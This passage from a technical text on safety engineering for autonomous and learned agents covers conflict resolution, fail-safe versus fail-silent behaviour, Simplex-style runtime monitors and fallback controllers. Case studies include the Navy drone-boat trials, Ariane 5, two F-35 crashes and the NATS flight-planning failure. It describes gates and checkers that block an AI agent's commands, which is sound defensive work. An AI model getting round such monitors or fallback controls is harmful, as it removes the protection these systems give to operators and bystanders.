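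Contradictory inputs are easier to resolve if the agent separates conflicts over what to do from conflicts over what is true. An operator who orders a valve closed despite a rule against it may have the authority to override the rule. But if the operator reports that the valve is already closed while a sensor shows it open, that authority doesn't determine whether the valve is closed. The agent should treat the report and the sensor reading as conflicting measurements and check them against other evidence, such as the fuel flow.

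*Fixed priority* is the simplest way to settle a conflict over what to do. The designer ranks the sources, for example safety limits above the operator's orders and those above any text the agent finds in a log, and the agent always follows the higher-ranked source. The method is fast and predictable, but the highest-ranked source can be wrong. At Eielson, the pilot's stick movements reached the control surfaces only through the control law, so a false vote that the wheels were on the ground took precedence over a pilot who could see that the jet was flying.

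Bansal and colleagues relax fixed priority by letting the learned system revise an unsafe action before the safety layer overrides it. When a proposed action breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint back and requests a new action. The car carries out the new action if it satisfies the constraint. Otherwise the safety layer substitutes its own safe action. Suppose the learned system plans to continue at 50 km/h, but an obstacle makes any speed above 30 km/h unsafe. An earlier version of the design could only stop the car, but this one lets the learned system plan again at 30 km/h.

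They also prove that the final action always satisfies the constraints. The proof is short because the car carries out a proposed action only if it passes a check, and otherwise takes an action already known to be safe. But the proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that a safe action always exists. It also assumes that the safety software is working within the conditions it was designed for, which would not have held for an F-35 with ice in its struts.

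Fixed priority is straightforward in ordinary code, but a language model has to learn it. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 tasks in which instructions from sources of different rank either agreed or conflicted. Every model did much worse when they conflicted, and the best openly available model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date, but it shows that a model won't necessarily follow a ranking stated in its prompt. Jang and colleagues' warning to their robot policies to stay still also failed. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore enforce any rule that must always take priority.

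*Asking* works better when the ranking doesn't settle the matter or the instruction is ambiguous. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a robot planner that decides when to ask. A language model lists several possible next steps and scores each one. Conformal prediction, which can also set a detector's alarm threshold, then determines which steps remain plausible. The robot carries out the step if only one remains and asks a person if there are several. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl to use.

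Asking a person takes time, and the machine needs something safe to do while it waits. The person also needs better information than the agent has, and the call at Eielson shows that they may not have it. A useful question therefore includes the conflicting evidence. "The struts indicate ground, but height is increasing" gives an engineer much more information than "landing gear fault".

The remaining option is to *take an action that is acceptable under every reading* of the situation. Suppose an operator orders an agent to heat a tank, and a standing rule forbids heating it when it is empty. One level gauge indicates a full tank and the other an empty one. The costs might be:

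| Action | Cost if the tank is full | Cost if the tank is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Heat it now | 0 | 100 |
| Add water, then heat it | 20 (overflow) | 1 |
| Wait and have someone look | 2 | 2 |

Waiting would never be the best choice if the agent knew the level, but it has the smallest worst-case loss of the three options. The agent can choose it without working out which gauge is right. However, waiting can be too cautious. If the agent had good reason to put the chance of an empty tank below 2 percent, heating the tank at once would lead to a smaller average loss.

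This approach also combines well with the others. In the two-bowl case, a robot that can't reach anyone can still reasonably choose the plastic bowl, because that does no damage even if the person meant the metal one. At Eielson, staying in the flight control law would probably have been acceptable whether the jet was on the runway or above it.

Sometimes no safe default action exists. In Lamport and colleagues' method for the Byzantine generals problem, a lieutenant who receives no order treats it as an order to retreat, and retreat can also be the default when the messages produce no majority. The method ensures that the loyal generals agree, but defaulting to retreat protects the army only if retreating is safe.

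## Stopping, carrying on or falling silent

A control system that can't tell which of its inputs are right still has to do something on its next cycle. It can stop the machine, keep it running on the information it has left, or shut off the doubtful component and let the others keep working without it. Engineers have names for these behaviours but use them loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) listed 22 publications on automated driving that use such names without defining them, and found that the definitions in other publications partly conflict. They then wrote stricter definitions for cars, which should also suit other machines.

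### The definitions

Everything starts from the *safe state*, which Stolte and colleagues define as a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For a given combination of faults f, they ask whether the system stays in a safe state and whether it still performs its function. A number o(f) records the answers:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and performs its function
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but doesn't perform its function
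- o(f) = −1 otherwise

If o(f) is 1, the definitions also compare the performance still available, p(f), with the nominal performance, p(nom). Nominal performance is what people expect of the system when it has no faults.

| Behaviour | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ p(nom) | An aircraft loses one of three flight computers and flies as well as before |
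| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p(f) < p(nom) | A car with an engine fault "limps home" at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | A train loses its signal and brakes to a halt |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | A car loses its steering on a motorway |

Some authors use looser definitions, calling a system fail-operational if it maintains a minimal level of service, or if it keeps its core function only until it reaches a safe state. The difference could matter in a contract, because a navy that ordered "fail-operational" engines under a looser definition might get engines that run at a tenth of their power after a fault.

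The formulas define each term for a particular fault f, so a machine can be fail-operational for one fault and fail-unsafe for another. Calling it "fail-safe" without naming the fault is therefore incomplete. With n distinct faults there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 faults. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can label a whole system without knowing all the combinations, and they doubt whether engineers can always divide a complex system's problems into separate faults.

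The difficulty is worse for a learned agent. An engineer can list a fault like "camera 2 goes dark" in advance, but usually adds "the network misses grey boats against a low sun" only after it has happened. The definitions also assume that the designers specified the system adequately and accounted for all its technical limitations, which is rarely true of a trained network.

A *fail-silent* component delivers either a correct output or none. Stolte and colleagues leave this term out of their taxonomy, partly because other authors don't separate it clearly from "fail-safe". They also argue that complete silence is hard to imagine, since when a component that normally transmits continuously stops, its silence gives the other components information. That seems a better reason to design the silence carefully than to drop the term. A *fail-stop* component halts in a way that other components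 can reliably detect.

Falling silent is much safer when the rest of the system can detect the silence. Suppose an obstacle detector on a boat sends a message only when it finds an obstacle. If the detector fails, the autopilot receives nothing and continues as if the water ahead were clear, so the silence has the same effect as a wrong output. If the detector instead sends a message ten times a second, even when it finds nothing, the autopilot can treat a missing message as a fault.

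### A silent part in a system that carries on

What a component does and what the whole system does are separate matters. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, push on the same steering rack, and their torques add up:

total torque = torque of A + torque of B.

Suppose that the steering needs 8 newton-metres of torque for normal driving and at least 4 for driving safely at a lower speed. Motor A develops a fault, and a safety mechanism shuts it off so that it turns freely. Motor A is fail-safe because it has stopped working in a controlled way. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply 8 newton-metres alone, and fail-degraded if it can supply only 5.

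This works because the failed motor goes limp, which leaves the other with more work but with all its torque available for steering. If motor A instead jammed at 5 newton-metres to the left and motor B could supply only 5, B could at best cancel A out, and the car couldn't turn right.

A system can also be safe when one of its components fails dangerously. In Stolte and colleagues' second example, the normal driving software of an automated car can fail in a way that would leave the car unsafe. A separate system called Safe Halt then stops the car along an emergency path, using an independent obstacle detector to avoid collisions. But Safe Halt depends on the normal driving software having planned that path correctly before it failed. If a bad map had already corrupted the plan, the obstacle detector would still prevent a collision on the way, but it might not prevent the car from stopping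 on a level crossing.

Car standards call the end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Stolte and colleagues point out that it need not be a safe state, because the lowest risk the car can reach may still be too high. Other road users also have to adapt to a car that has pulled over. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane because it has classed its camera data as unreliable, the traffic behind it has to deal with part of the problem.

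### Choosing a behaviour

Factories have usually chosen to stop. In *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, called stopping as fast as possible after any fault a "dogma" of industrial safety. ZVEI's members sell the equipment involved. The great merit of stopping a machine by cutting its power is that it needs no working computer, and a power outage has the same effect.

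But sometimes the loss of power is dangerous, for instance when a clamp opens and drops a heavy tool. Frequent stops also tempt workers to tamper with the safety equipment. ZVEI therefore proposed letting machines with two-channel safety functions finish the current step, or run for a limited time, after one channel fails. The machine first has to evaluate the fault, because some faults still require an immediate stop.

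Faults with *systematic* causes belong to that group. A systematic cause is built into the design, unlike random wear, which can break one relay and leave the next one working. Most of a learned agent's mistakes are systematic in this sense, because every copy of the network shares them. ZVEI's argument for carrying on therefore gives little support for keeping a machine running once its learned agent has started making mistakes, even if a second copy of the agent is available.

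Four questions decide most cases: whether a safe state exists, whether the machine can reach it in time, who depends on the output, and whether a wrong output is worse than none. Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Stopping helps only if

time to detect the fault + time to react + time to reach the safe state < time until harm.

A fighter approaching a runway at 75 metres per second on a 3° slope descends 75 × sin 3° ≈ 3.9 metres every second. From a height of 60 metres, it reaches the ground in about 15 seconds. A pilot can't work through a checklist in that time, though a computer can easily switch to another sensor.

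| Question | Ship propulsion | Fighter on final approach | Drone boat | Air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe state? | Stopped, in open water and out of combat | None in the air | Stopped, if others can avoid it | Holding fire, unless an attack is under way |
| Can it be reached in time? | Often, though a large ship coasts for minutes | Only by landing, which needs working controls | Usually within seconds | At once |
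| Who depends on the output? | The crew and nearby ships | The pilot and people below | Nearby boats and their crews | Friendly aircraft and the people it defends |
| Is a wrong output worse than none? | Yes in harbour, often not at sea | Either can be fatal | Yes, near people | Usually for a launch order, less often for a warning |
| Suitable behaviour | Fail-degraded | Fail-operational, with fail-silent parts | Fail-safe, or fail-degraded in traffic | Fail-silent for firing, fail-degraded for tracking and warning |

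These answers are judgements, and several depend on the circumstances. The Yorktown's stop was embarrassing off Virginia and could have been fatal in battle. Even reduced power helps a ship, because a rudder does little without water flowing past it. When orders over the network become invalid, a sensible design would keep the engines at a moderate speed and give the crew local control. In harbour, though, holding the last speed could drive the ship into the pier.

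The fighter has to keep flying, so it needs parts that can stop working without disabling the rest. But carrying on isn't safe in itself. The computers of the F-35 that crashed at Eielson kept moving the control surfaces, following rules meant for an aircraft on the ground.

Contradictory data are a strong reason for an air-defence battery to withhold a launch order, because an unjustified launch can kill a friendly crew. But the people behind the battery rely on it, and they can't respond to a failure they don't know about. The Patriot at Dhahran searched for the incoming Scud in the wrong place and gave no sign of a fault. A battery that detects that its tracking is unreliable should report this at once, so that a neighbouring battery can cover the gap or the crew can restart the computer.

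### Stopping at sea: the drone-boat trials of 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, an autonomy program made by the American company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) made the outcome public that November. According to the passage reproduced in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats "rejected their inputs and automatically idled", which left them dead in the water and a hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them in through the night and finished at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of boats that failed at over a dozen, though the passage could be read as saying that all 30 did.

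It is unclear whether the boats idled by design. "Automatically" suggests that the software was programmed to idle them when it couldn't accept its inputs, but a fault can also leave an engine idling. Anduril's reply doesn't establish which happened. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company attributed the towing to a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed, and argued that exercises joining systems built on different assumptions are the right place for such problems to appear.

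That is a fair description of what tests are for, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that without an immediate correction there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. Both statements can be true, because the tow crews were there that night but wouldn't be in a war.

Even if idling was the intended response, it was a poor safe state because an idling boat, unlike a stopped train, drifts. In a one-knot current it travels ten nautical miles in ten hours, possibly into a shipping lane. The number of boats was also a problem. A single tow can remove one idle boat, but clearing a dozen drifting obstacles takes all night.

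The boats almost certainly stopped for a shared reason. Even if each of 30 boats had an independent 10 percent chance of stalling, which is a high rate, more than 12 would stall together only about once in 430,000 launches. Boats with the same software and the same kind of inputs don't fail independently, so a designer who judges a stop safe for one boat also has to check whether it is safe for the whole fleet to stop at once.

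A stop can also be dangerous because other machines carry on. In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. Reuters reported that officials were still trying to fix a software problem when a second drone boat hit the first and went over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat by sight as a Saronic Corsair and the other as a BlackSea GARC. The GARC came in at high speed and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

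Nobody has explained publicly why the GARC didn't avoid the stalled Corsair. Its sensors may have missed the boat, or its software may not have been set to avoid obstacles. Either way, the Corsair could have stopped safely only if the boats around it had known it was stopping or detected it. Stolte and colleagues likewise say that nobody can judge whether a car is in a safe state without considering the neighbouring systems. A boat that stops should therefore broadcast its position and condition, preferably from a small separate transmitter that still works when the main computer fails.

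An accident on 23 June showed that a machine can also leave a safe state too easily. A support vessel was towing a GARC, whose engine was in neutral and whose autonomy was turned off, out to sea. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the autonomy mode. The software, made by L3Harris, then required the boat to stay 80 metres away from every other object, although it was tied to the support vessel.

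The tow line was presumably shorter than 80 metres, so the drone had contradictory inputs, with a rule to get away and a rope that prevented it. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towing vessel until that vessel capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain had no way to take control of the drone. Another crew rescued him, and he was not seriously hurt.

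Reuters' only source for the cause, an unnamed person, blamed both this accident and the July collision on a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. Manson's account is more specific, and the repair fits it. The developers added a prominent display of the boat's current mode and a physical button to block accidental commands, since a message from the dock can't press a button on the boat. Two German textbooks cited by Stolte and colleagues state the general principle that a fail-safe system must stay in its safe state until someone takes an additional step, such as an external reset.

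Barrett's *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that the GARC has since taken part in live firing, and Naval News' *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (2026) describes a later, successful demonstration of Lattice off California. However, a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how a system handles bad inputs unless the testers deliberately supply some.

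### Silence in flight: Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a running spare with the same hardware and software. The onboard computer used the active unit's data to steer the engine nozzles, and could switch to the spare if that unit failed. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) summarises the official inquiry, which found that the flight was normal for 36 seconds and then both units failed.

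*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to software that aligned the rocket's inertial reference systems before launch and kept running after lift-off, when it no longer served a purpose. The developers had reused it from Ariane 4, which had a reason to keep it running briefly after lift-off. The software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large, and the unprotected conversion caused the processor to raise an exception.

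The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The spare unit shut down first and the active unit less than a tenth of a second later, so the onboard computer had no working unit to switch to.

The active unit kept transmitting, but it sent a diagnostic pattern over the channel that normally carried flight data. The onboard computer read the pattern as an orientation far off course and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct an error that didn't exist. The rocket turned until its angle of attack exceeded 20 degrees. Air loads tore off the boosters, and the self-destruct system then destroyed the rest.

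One extra bit could have marked the pattern as diagnostic, and a computer programmed to check that bit would not have made the false correction. The rocket would probably still have been lost, because the computer would have had no orientation data and a large rocket needs constant steering. Falling silent is useful when something else can take over, but on Ariane 5 the only alternative was an identical unit that had measured nearly the same motion, overflowed at nearly the same moment and shut down under the same instruction.

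The Inquiry Board criticised the shutdown itself. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down one unit and switch to its twin. The Board recommended that sensors should instead keep sending the best data they can. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also lists checking the range of every variable and, where possible, confining an exception to the task that caused it. That last measure alone would probably have saved the flight, because the alignment task would have stopped while the unit went on measuring the rocket's orientation correctly.

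On Ariane 5, a wrong number would have been better than none, because nothing used the alignment result after lift-off. The software could have clamped the result to 32,767 or replaced it with zero without affecting the flight. In his criticism of the Yorktown, DiGiorgio imagined a pocket calculator that carries on with a made-up zero after an impossible calculation, and that behaviour would have been safe on Ariane 5. But on the Schiaparelli lander, carrying on with a clamped number led to a crash, because the software used the number to work out which way was up. Designers need to know what the receiver does with a value before they can choose between sending a rough one and sending nothing.

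### Why a learned agent cannot be fail-silent by itself

A fail-silent component has to catch its errors before they leave it. Designers of conventional computers often achieve this by running the same program on two processors with the same inputs and using a simple comparator to block the output whenever the results differ. If a stray particle flips a bit in one processor, the other still has the right result, so the two disagree and the pair outputs nothing.

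Duplication is much less effective for a learned agent. As in a vote, two copies of one network make the same mistakes, and even different networks share many of them, so the comparator doesn't detect these errors. A pair of copies is fail-silent for a flipped bit but not for the network's own mistakes, which are likely to be far more common.

Training the agent to abstain is worth doing because it reduces the number of wrong outputs, but it doesn't make the agent fail-silent. The decision to abstain comes from the same kind of learned calculation as the answer, so an input unlike the training data can cause errors in both at once. The robot policies that learned to stay still after an empty instruction still moved when someone asked for an object that wasn't there.

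There is also a problem of definition. A comparator can check that two numbers are equal, but no simple program can check whether the shape in a picture is really a boat, or there would be no need for the network. Only some properties of an output lend themselves to such a check. For a drone boat, ordinary code can test whether the rudder command is within limits, whether the route crosses charted land, and whether the boat could stop in the clear water ahead. The last test requires

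speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) ≤ clear distance.

With a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared and 75 metres of clear water, the boat may travel at up to 15 metres per second. If the clear distance shrinks to 30 metres, the limit falls to about 9.5. A real rule would first subtract the distance that the boat covers before it starts to slow down. The check works the same way whether the network calls the obstacle a boat or a buoy, but it needs a sensor that detects the obstacle, and that sensor shouldn't be the camera that the network uses.

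Even a good checker misses some errors. Suppose that an agent makes 36,000 decisions an hour and one in 1,000 is wrong, which gives 36 wrong outputs an hour. A checker that catches 99 percent of them lets one through about every three hours. If the checker is another network, and the inputs that mislead the agent also mislead the checker half the time, at least 18 wrong outputs an hour get through. It is more accurate to call the agent and checker together fail-silent only for the errors that the checker can detect, and to list those errors.

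The checker must also be able to block the agent's commands. The safest arrangement puts a gate between the agent and the actuator, in ordinary code or a simple circuit, which stays closed unless the latest command has passed its checks. The gate also closes if the checker crashes. Each command should carry a sequence number and an expiry time, because a frozen agent may otherwise leave its last command in force. Once a serious fault has closed the gate, it should stay closed until a person or a separate system resets it, because otherwise an agent that is wrong half the time will repeatedly switch the machine on and off.

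The receiver has to recognise the silence and have a response ready. Ariane 5's computer did neither. The same mistake is easy to make with a language-model agent, because it reports problems in ordinary text. Suppose that software expects a pressure and takes the first number in the agent's reply. If the agent replies that the gauge returned error 404, the software reads a pressure of 404. A separate status field prevents this, provided that the receiver ignores any number unless the status is good.

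A language-model agent can also fall silent partway through a series of changes. If it has to change five valve settings and the gate blocks its commands after the third, the machine is left with a combination of settings that nobody chose and that may be more dangerous than either the old settings or the new ones. A database can apply all five changes together or not at all, but valves move one at a time, so the plan needs an order in which the machine can safely stop after any step.

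## Switching to a fallback controller

A gate that blocks a learned agent's commands leaves the machine without a controller. A car on an empty street can brake, but an aircraft in flight or a ship in a narrow channel still needs steering. Engineers therefore add a *fallback controller*, which is simpler than the main one and easier to verify. It has to take over early enough to prevent an accident, because no controller can prevent a crash once a car is five metres from a wall at motorway speed.

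### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design with a fallback is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. Bansal and colleagues, Sha among them, based their driverless-car design on it. Simplex has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a verified fallback, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the machine. A learned agent would be the unverified controller. A typical modern version repeats these steps many times a second:

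1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in at the next check if it carried out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety from the predicted state.
4. If it could, the actuators receive the agent's command. If not, the fallback takes over at once, from the present state.

The last step works because the present state passed the same check one cycle earlier. If the machine starts in a state from which the fallback can recover, and the monitor allows only commands that lead to another such state, then the fallback can always recover. This argument depends on the fallback, the prediction and the check all being correct, but it requires no proof about the agent, so it holds even for a large neural network that nobody understands.

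Other designs avoid a sudden handover. A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the agent's command that keeps the machine safe. A *blending* design mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − w) × agent's command + w × fallback's command,

where w rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases. Mixing two good commands can produce a bad one. If the agent steers 10° left around a post and the fallback steers 10° right, a value of w = 0.5 sends the machine straight into the post. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn about such cancellation. They also note that safety filters can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which engineers call *chattering*.

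### The recoverable set and when to switch

The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the fallback, taking over at once, would keep the machine within its safety limits and bring it to a state it can hold. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car moving at 10 metres per second towards a wall five metres away is outside the set if the fallback can't stop it or steer it clear in time.

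For a fallback that brakes in a straight line, engineers can calculate the set by hand. Let v be the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The car needs a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, travels 3 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres while braking. The fallback controller must therefore take over at least 13 metres before an obstacle.

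| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed with 5 m/s² of braking | Distance needed with 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 m | 6.5 m |
| 10 | 13 m | 23 m |
| 20 | 46 m | 86 m |

The monitor must also allow for the time between checks. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers another metre before the next check, so the monitor must switch whenever the distance is below 14 metres. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car will be slightly faster at the next check, and the limit rises to about 14.5 metres. The monitor therefore needs the agent's proposed command as well as the car's present state.

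A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also trigger the switch, but it can't replace the distance rule, because its alarm may come when the car is already too close. The monitor must also recheck the agent's last command on every cycle, not only when the command arrives, because a language-model agent might take five seconds to reply, and the car covers 50 metres in that time.

### What happened on a real robot

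The proof of safety depends on a model of how the machine moves, and Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of an imperfect model. Their wheeled robot, a prototype for tasks such as parcel delivery, had to stay within one metre of a path. The fallbacks were a slower and a faster version of a conventional path-following controller, and the slower version could recover from more states.

They first used a simulation with the same equations as the safety analysis. In 4,000 runs, they reversed the main controller's turning commands for three seconds. The monitor looked only one control period ahead, which was 0.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed badly:

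| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m |

The safety analysis had left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier, which gave the fallback controller more margin to handle these effects. Jäger and colleagues found a long enough prediction by trial and error, so the real robot's safety depends on tests as well as the proof. They propose adding the missing effects to the analysis.

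The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available in each control period. Calculating the recoverable sets beforehand took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback, with a separate set for each range of path curvature. During a run, the monitor counted a state as recoverable only if it belonged to the set for every curvature the robot might soon meet. A car's monitor could similarly use the dry-road distances until there was reason to expect a slippery patch.

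The researchers also used the monitor with a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an outdoor track, the fallback took over three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. These results are encouraging, but there were only three runs, and the figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track.

With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the real robot broke the one-metre limit three times, always when both fallbacks were available. Jäger and colleagues attribute these violations to switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Having more controllers also gave the system more ways to switch at a bad moment.

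### The loss of an F-35 at Hill

Switching can itself cause an accident. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) describes an F-35A that crashed at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022 after its software switched repeatedly between two sources of data. The software was switching data sources rather than controllers, but a Simplex system that switches too often can fail in a similar way.

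The jet was the third of four returning from a training flight. Every aircraft leaves a wake of spinning air, so in the light wind that evening, the base's rules required about 2,700 metres between landing aircraft instead of the usual 900. The wingman who collected the weather report did not pass on that the wider spacing was in effect. The pilot followed roughly 900 to 1,200 metres behind the second jet.

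An F-35 measures the surrounding air with a probe and a flush pressure port on each side. Its air data software turns the measurements into quantities such as the angle of attack and passes them to an onboard model of the aircraft. The control laws use this model to calculate how far to move each control surface.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:08:27 | The jet enters the wake and the pilot feels a slight rumble |
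| 18:08:29 | A warning reports degraded air data |
| 18:08:30 | The jet leaves the wake, and the pilot selects full afterburner to abort the landing |
| 18:08:33 | The left wing drops sharply |
| 18:08:34 | The jet departs from controlled flight |
| 18:08:36 | The pilot ejects about 60 metres above the ground |

The turbulence disturbed all the probes and ports at once. The software excluded the left probe, which triggered the warning. The right probe's readings also went outside their limits several times in three seconds, without triggering a warning. Each time, the software switched from its primary data to a backup source, then switched back when the right probe's readings became acceptable again.

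With each change, the software added a smoothing value to the on-board model to prevent sudden movements of the control surfaces. Each value was meant to fade over four seconds, but the changes came faster than that, so the values added up until the model's angle of attack differed from the real one by more than 40 degrees. The control laws then calculated commands for flight conditions that didn't exist. A test pilot watching from the ground saw the control surfaces make huge, rapid movements. He estimated that the jet was flying 30 to 40 degrees sideways; the normal limit on approach was 8.

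The pilot had minor injuries. The crash destroyed the aircraft, a loss of $166.3 million.

Investigators repeated the sequence in a simulator, which cannot reproduce wake turbulence. They excluded the left probe and intermittently excluded the right one, and the simulated jet went out of control every time. More forceful corrections by the pilot made the loss of control more violent. The simulator did not match the aircraft exactly, but these results are good evidence that the switching, rather than the force of the turbulent air on the wings, brought the jet down.

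The board's president named the air data errors as the cause and the pilot's spacing as a contributing factor. Wider spacing would probably have prevented this crash, but it only makes wake encounters rarer and doesn't change how the smoothing values accumulate. Most of the F-35 pilots the board interviewed regularly flew through wakes, and this was the first known case in more than 600,000 flight hours in which a wake had such an effect. The investigators found that the flight control system and the air data hardware had operated as designed, so inspecting the aircraft for broken parts would not have revealed the danger.

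### How the smoothing values add up

Smoothing the switch to the backup is a sensible precaution. Suppose the primary source gives an angle of 4° and the backup gives 7°. An abrupt change would jerk the control surfaces, so the software first adds an offset of −3° to the backup's angle, which keeps the output at 4°, and then gradually shrinks the offset to zero.

The Air Force report doesn't give the size or exact timing of the values at Hill, so the sizes here are only illustrative. Let every change add one unit in the same direction, and let each unit fade linearly to zero over four seconds. A unit that is t seconds old has then shrunk to 1 − t ÷ 4. If the software changes source every half second, the total just after the sixth change is

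1 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.5 + 0.375 = 4.125,

or about 4.1 times a single addition. One second later, 2.6 units still remain. A lasting error of this kind would fit the sequence at Hill, where the wing dropped about three seconds after the jet had left the wake.

If the changes continue every d seconds, the total levels off, with peaks of (4 ÷ d + 1) ÷ 2 units when d divides evenly into four:

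| Seconds between changes | Highest total (units) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the additions have the same sign. In the example with 4° and 7°, switching to the backup adds −3° and switching back adds +3°, so the values nearly cancel. With alternating signs, six switches would leave less than 0.4 units. The values at Hill evidently did not cancel. The Air Force doesn't explain why, but turbulence may have kept altering the readings between switches.

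### Limiting repeated switching

The simplest remedy is a *minimum dwell time*, a period after each change during which the software may not change again. With a dwell time of four seconds, each smoothing value fades before the next one arrives, and the total never exceeds one unit. But the software shouldn't have to wait four seconds to leave a source that has just gone bad, so a better rule delays only the return to the primary source. The total could then reach two units at most, because the software could return after four seconds and leave again immediately. At Hill, where the second disturbance lasted three seconds, this rule would have allowed one change to the backup and one change back after the jet had left the wake. The Air Force doesn't say whether the backup data were good enough to land with.

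*Hysteresis* means using a stricter limit for returning than for leaving. Suppose the software leaves a source when its error exceeds 10 units, and the error runs 9, 11, 9, 11, 9. With a single limit, the software changes source four times. If it returns only when the error falls below 5, it changes once. This works well against small fluctuations around a limit, but less well against a disturbance strong enough to swing the error past both limits, as a wake might.

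The software can also *reset the smoothing value* at each change instead of adding to what remains of the old one. The rule is

new smoothing value = current output − reading of the new source.

In the earlier example, the primary source is at 4° and the backup is at 7°. When the software changes to the backup, the smoothing value is −3° and the output stays at 4°. Half a second later the value has faded to −2.625°, so the output is 4.375°. If the software then returns to the primary source, it discards the old value and sets the new one to 4.375° − 4° = 0.375°. The output doesn't jump, and if both sources are steady, it stays between 4° and 7° however often the software switches. This is probably the best remedy for what happened at Hill, because it prevents the accumulation without delaying any change, but it doesn't help if both sources are wrong.

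A Simplex system needs similar limits, especially on when it hands control back to the agent. In Jäger and colleagues' system, the agent regains control only when the robot's position and heading are close enough to the path that, according to their analysis, further switching can't destabilise the robot. Tightening this condition by up to 20 percent had no systematic effect on the robot's performance in simulation, probably because the states it allowed were already well inside the recoverable set.

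Many learned agents keep a memory of recent inputs, and a language-model agent keeps them in its text history, so a false value can still influence the agent after the sensor has recovered. Before returning control to the agent, the software should remove such values or restart the agent. It can also let the agent run for a few seconds without control and check its proposed commands against the same limits. The agent could be in an unfamiliar situation because of the fallback's own actions, since an emergency stop may leave a car at an angle across its lane. If the fallback has to take over again soon after returning control, it should keep control until a person has found the reason.

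### A backup that receives the same bad input

A fallback is useless if the input that made the main system fail makes the fallback fail too. Ariane 5 lost both of its inertial units this way. The same kind of failure stopped automatic flight plan processing at NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the cause.

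The software takes each flight plan and extracts the part of the route that lies in UK airspace. At 08:32 it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The European agency Eurocontrol had added waypoints to the airline's original plan, which is normal. The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then searched for an exit point that was also in the original plan. The first two candidates were Eurocontrol's additions, so it rejected them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same waypoint and produced a route in which the aircraft left UK airspace long before entering it.

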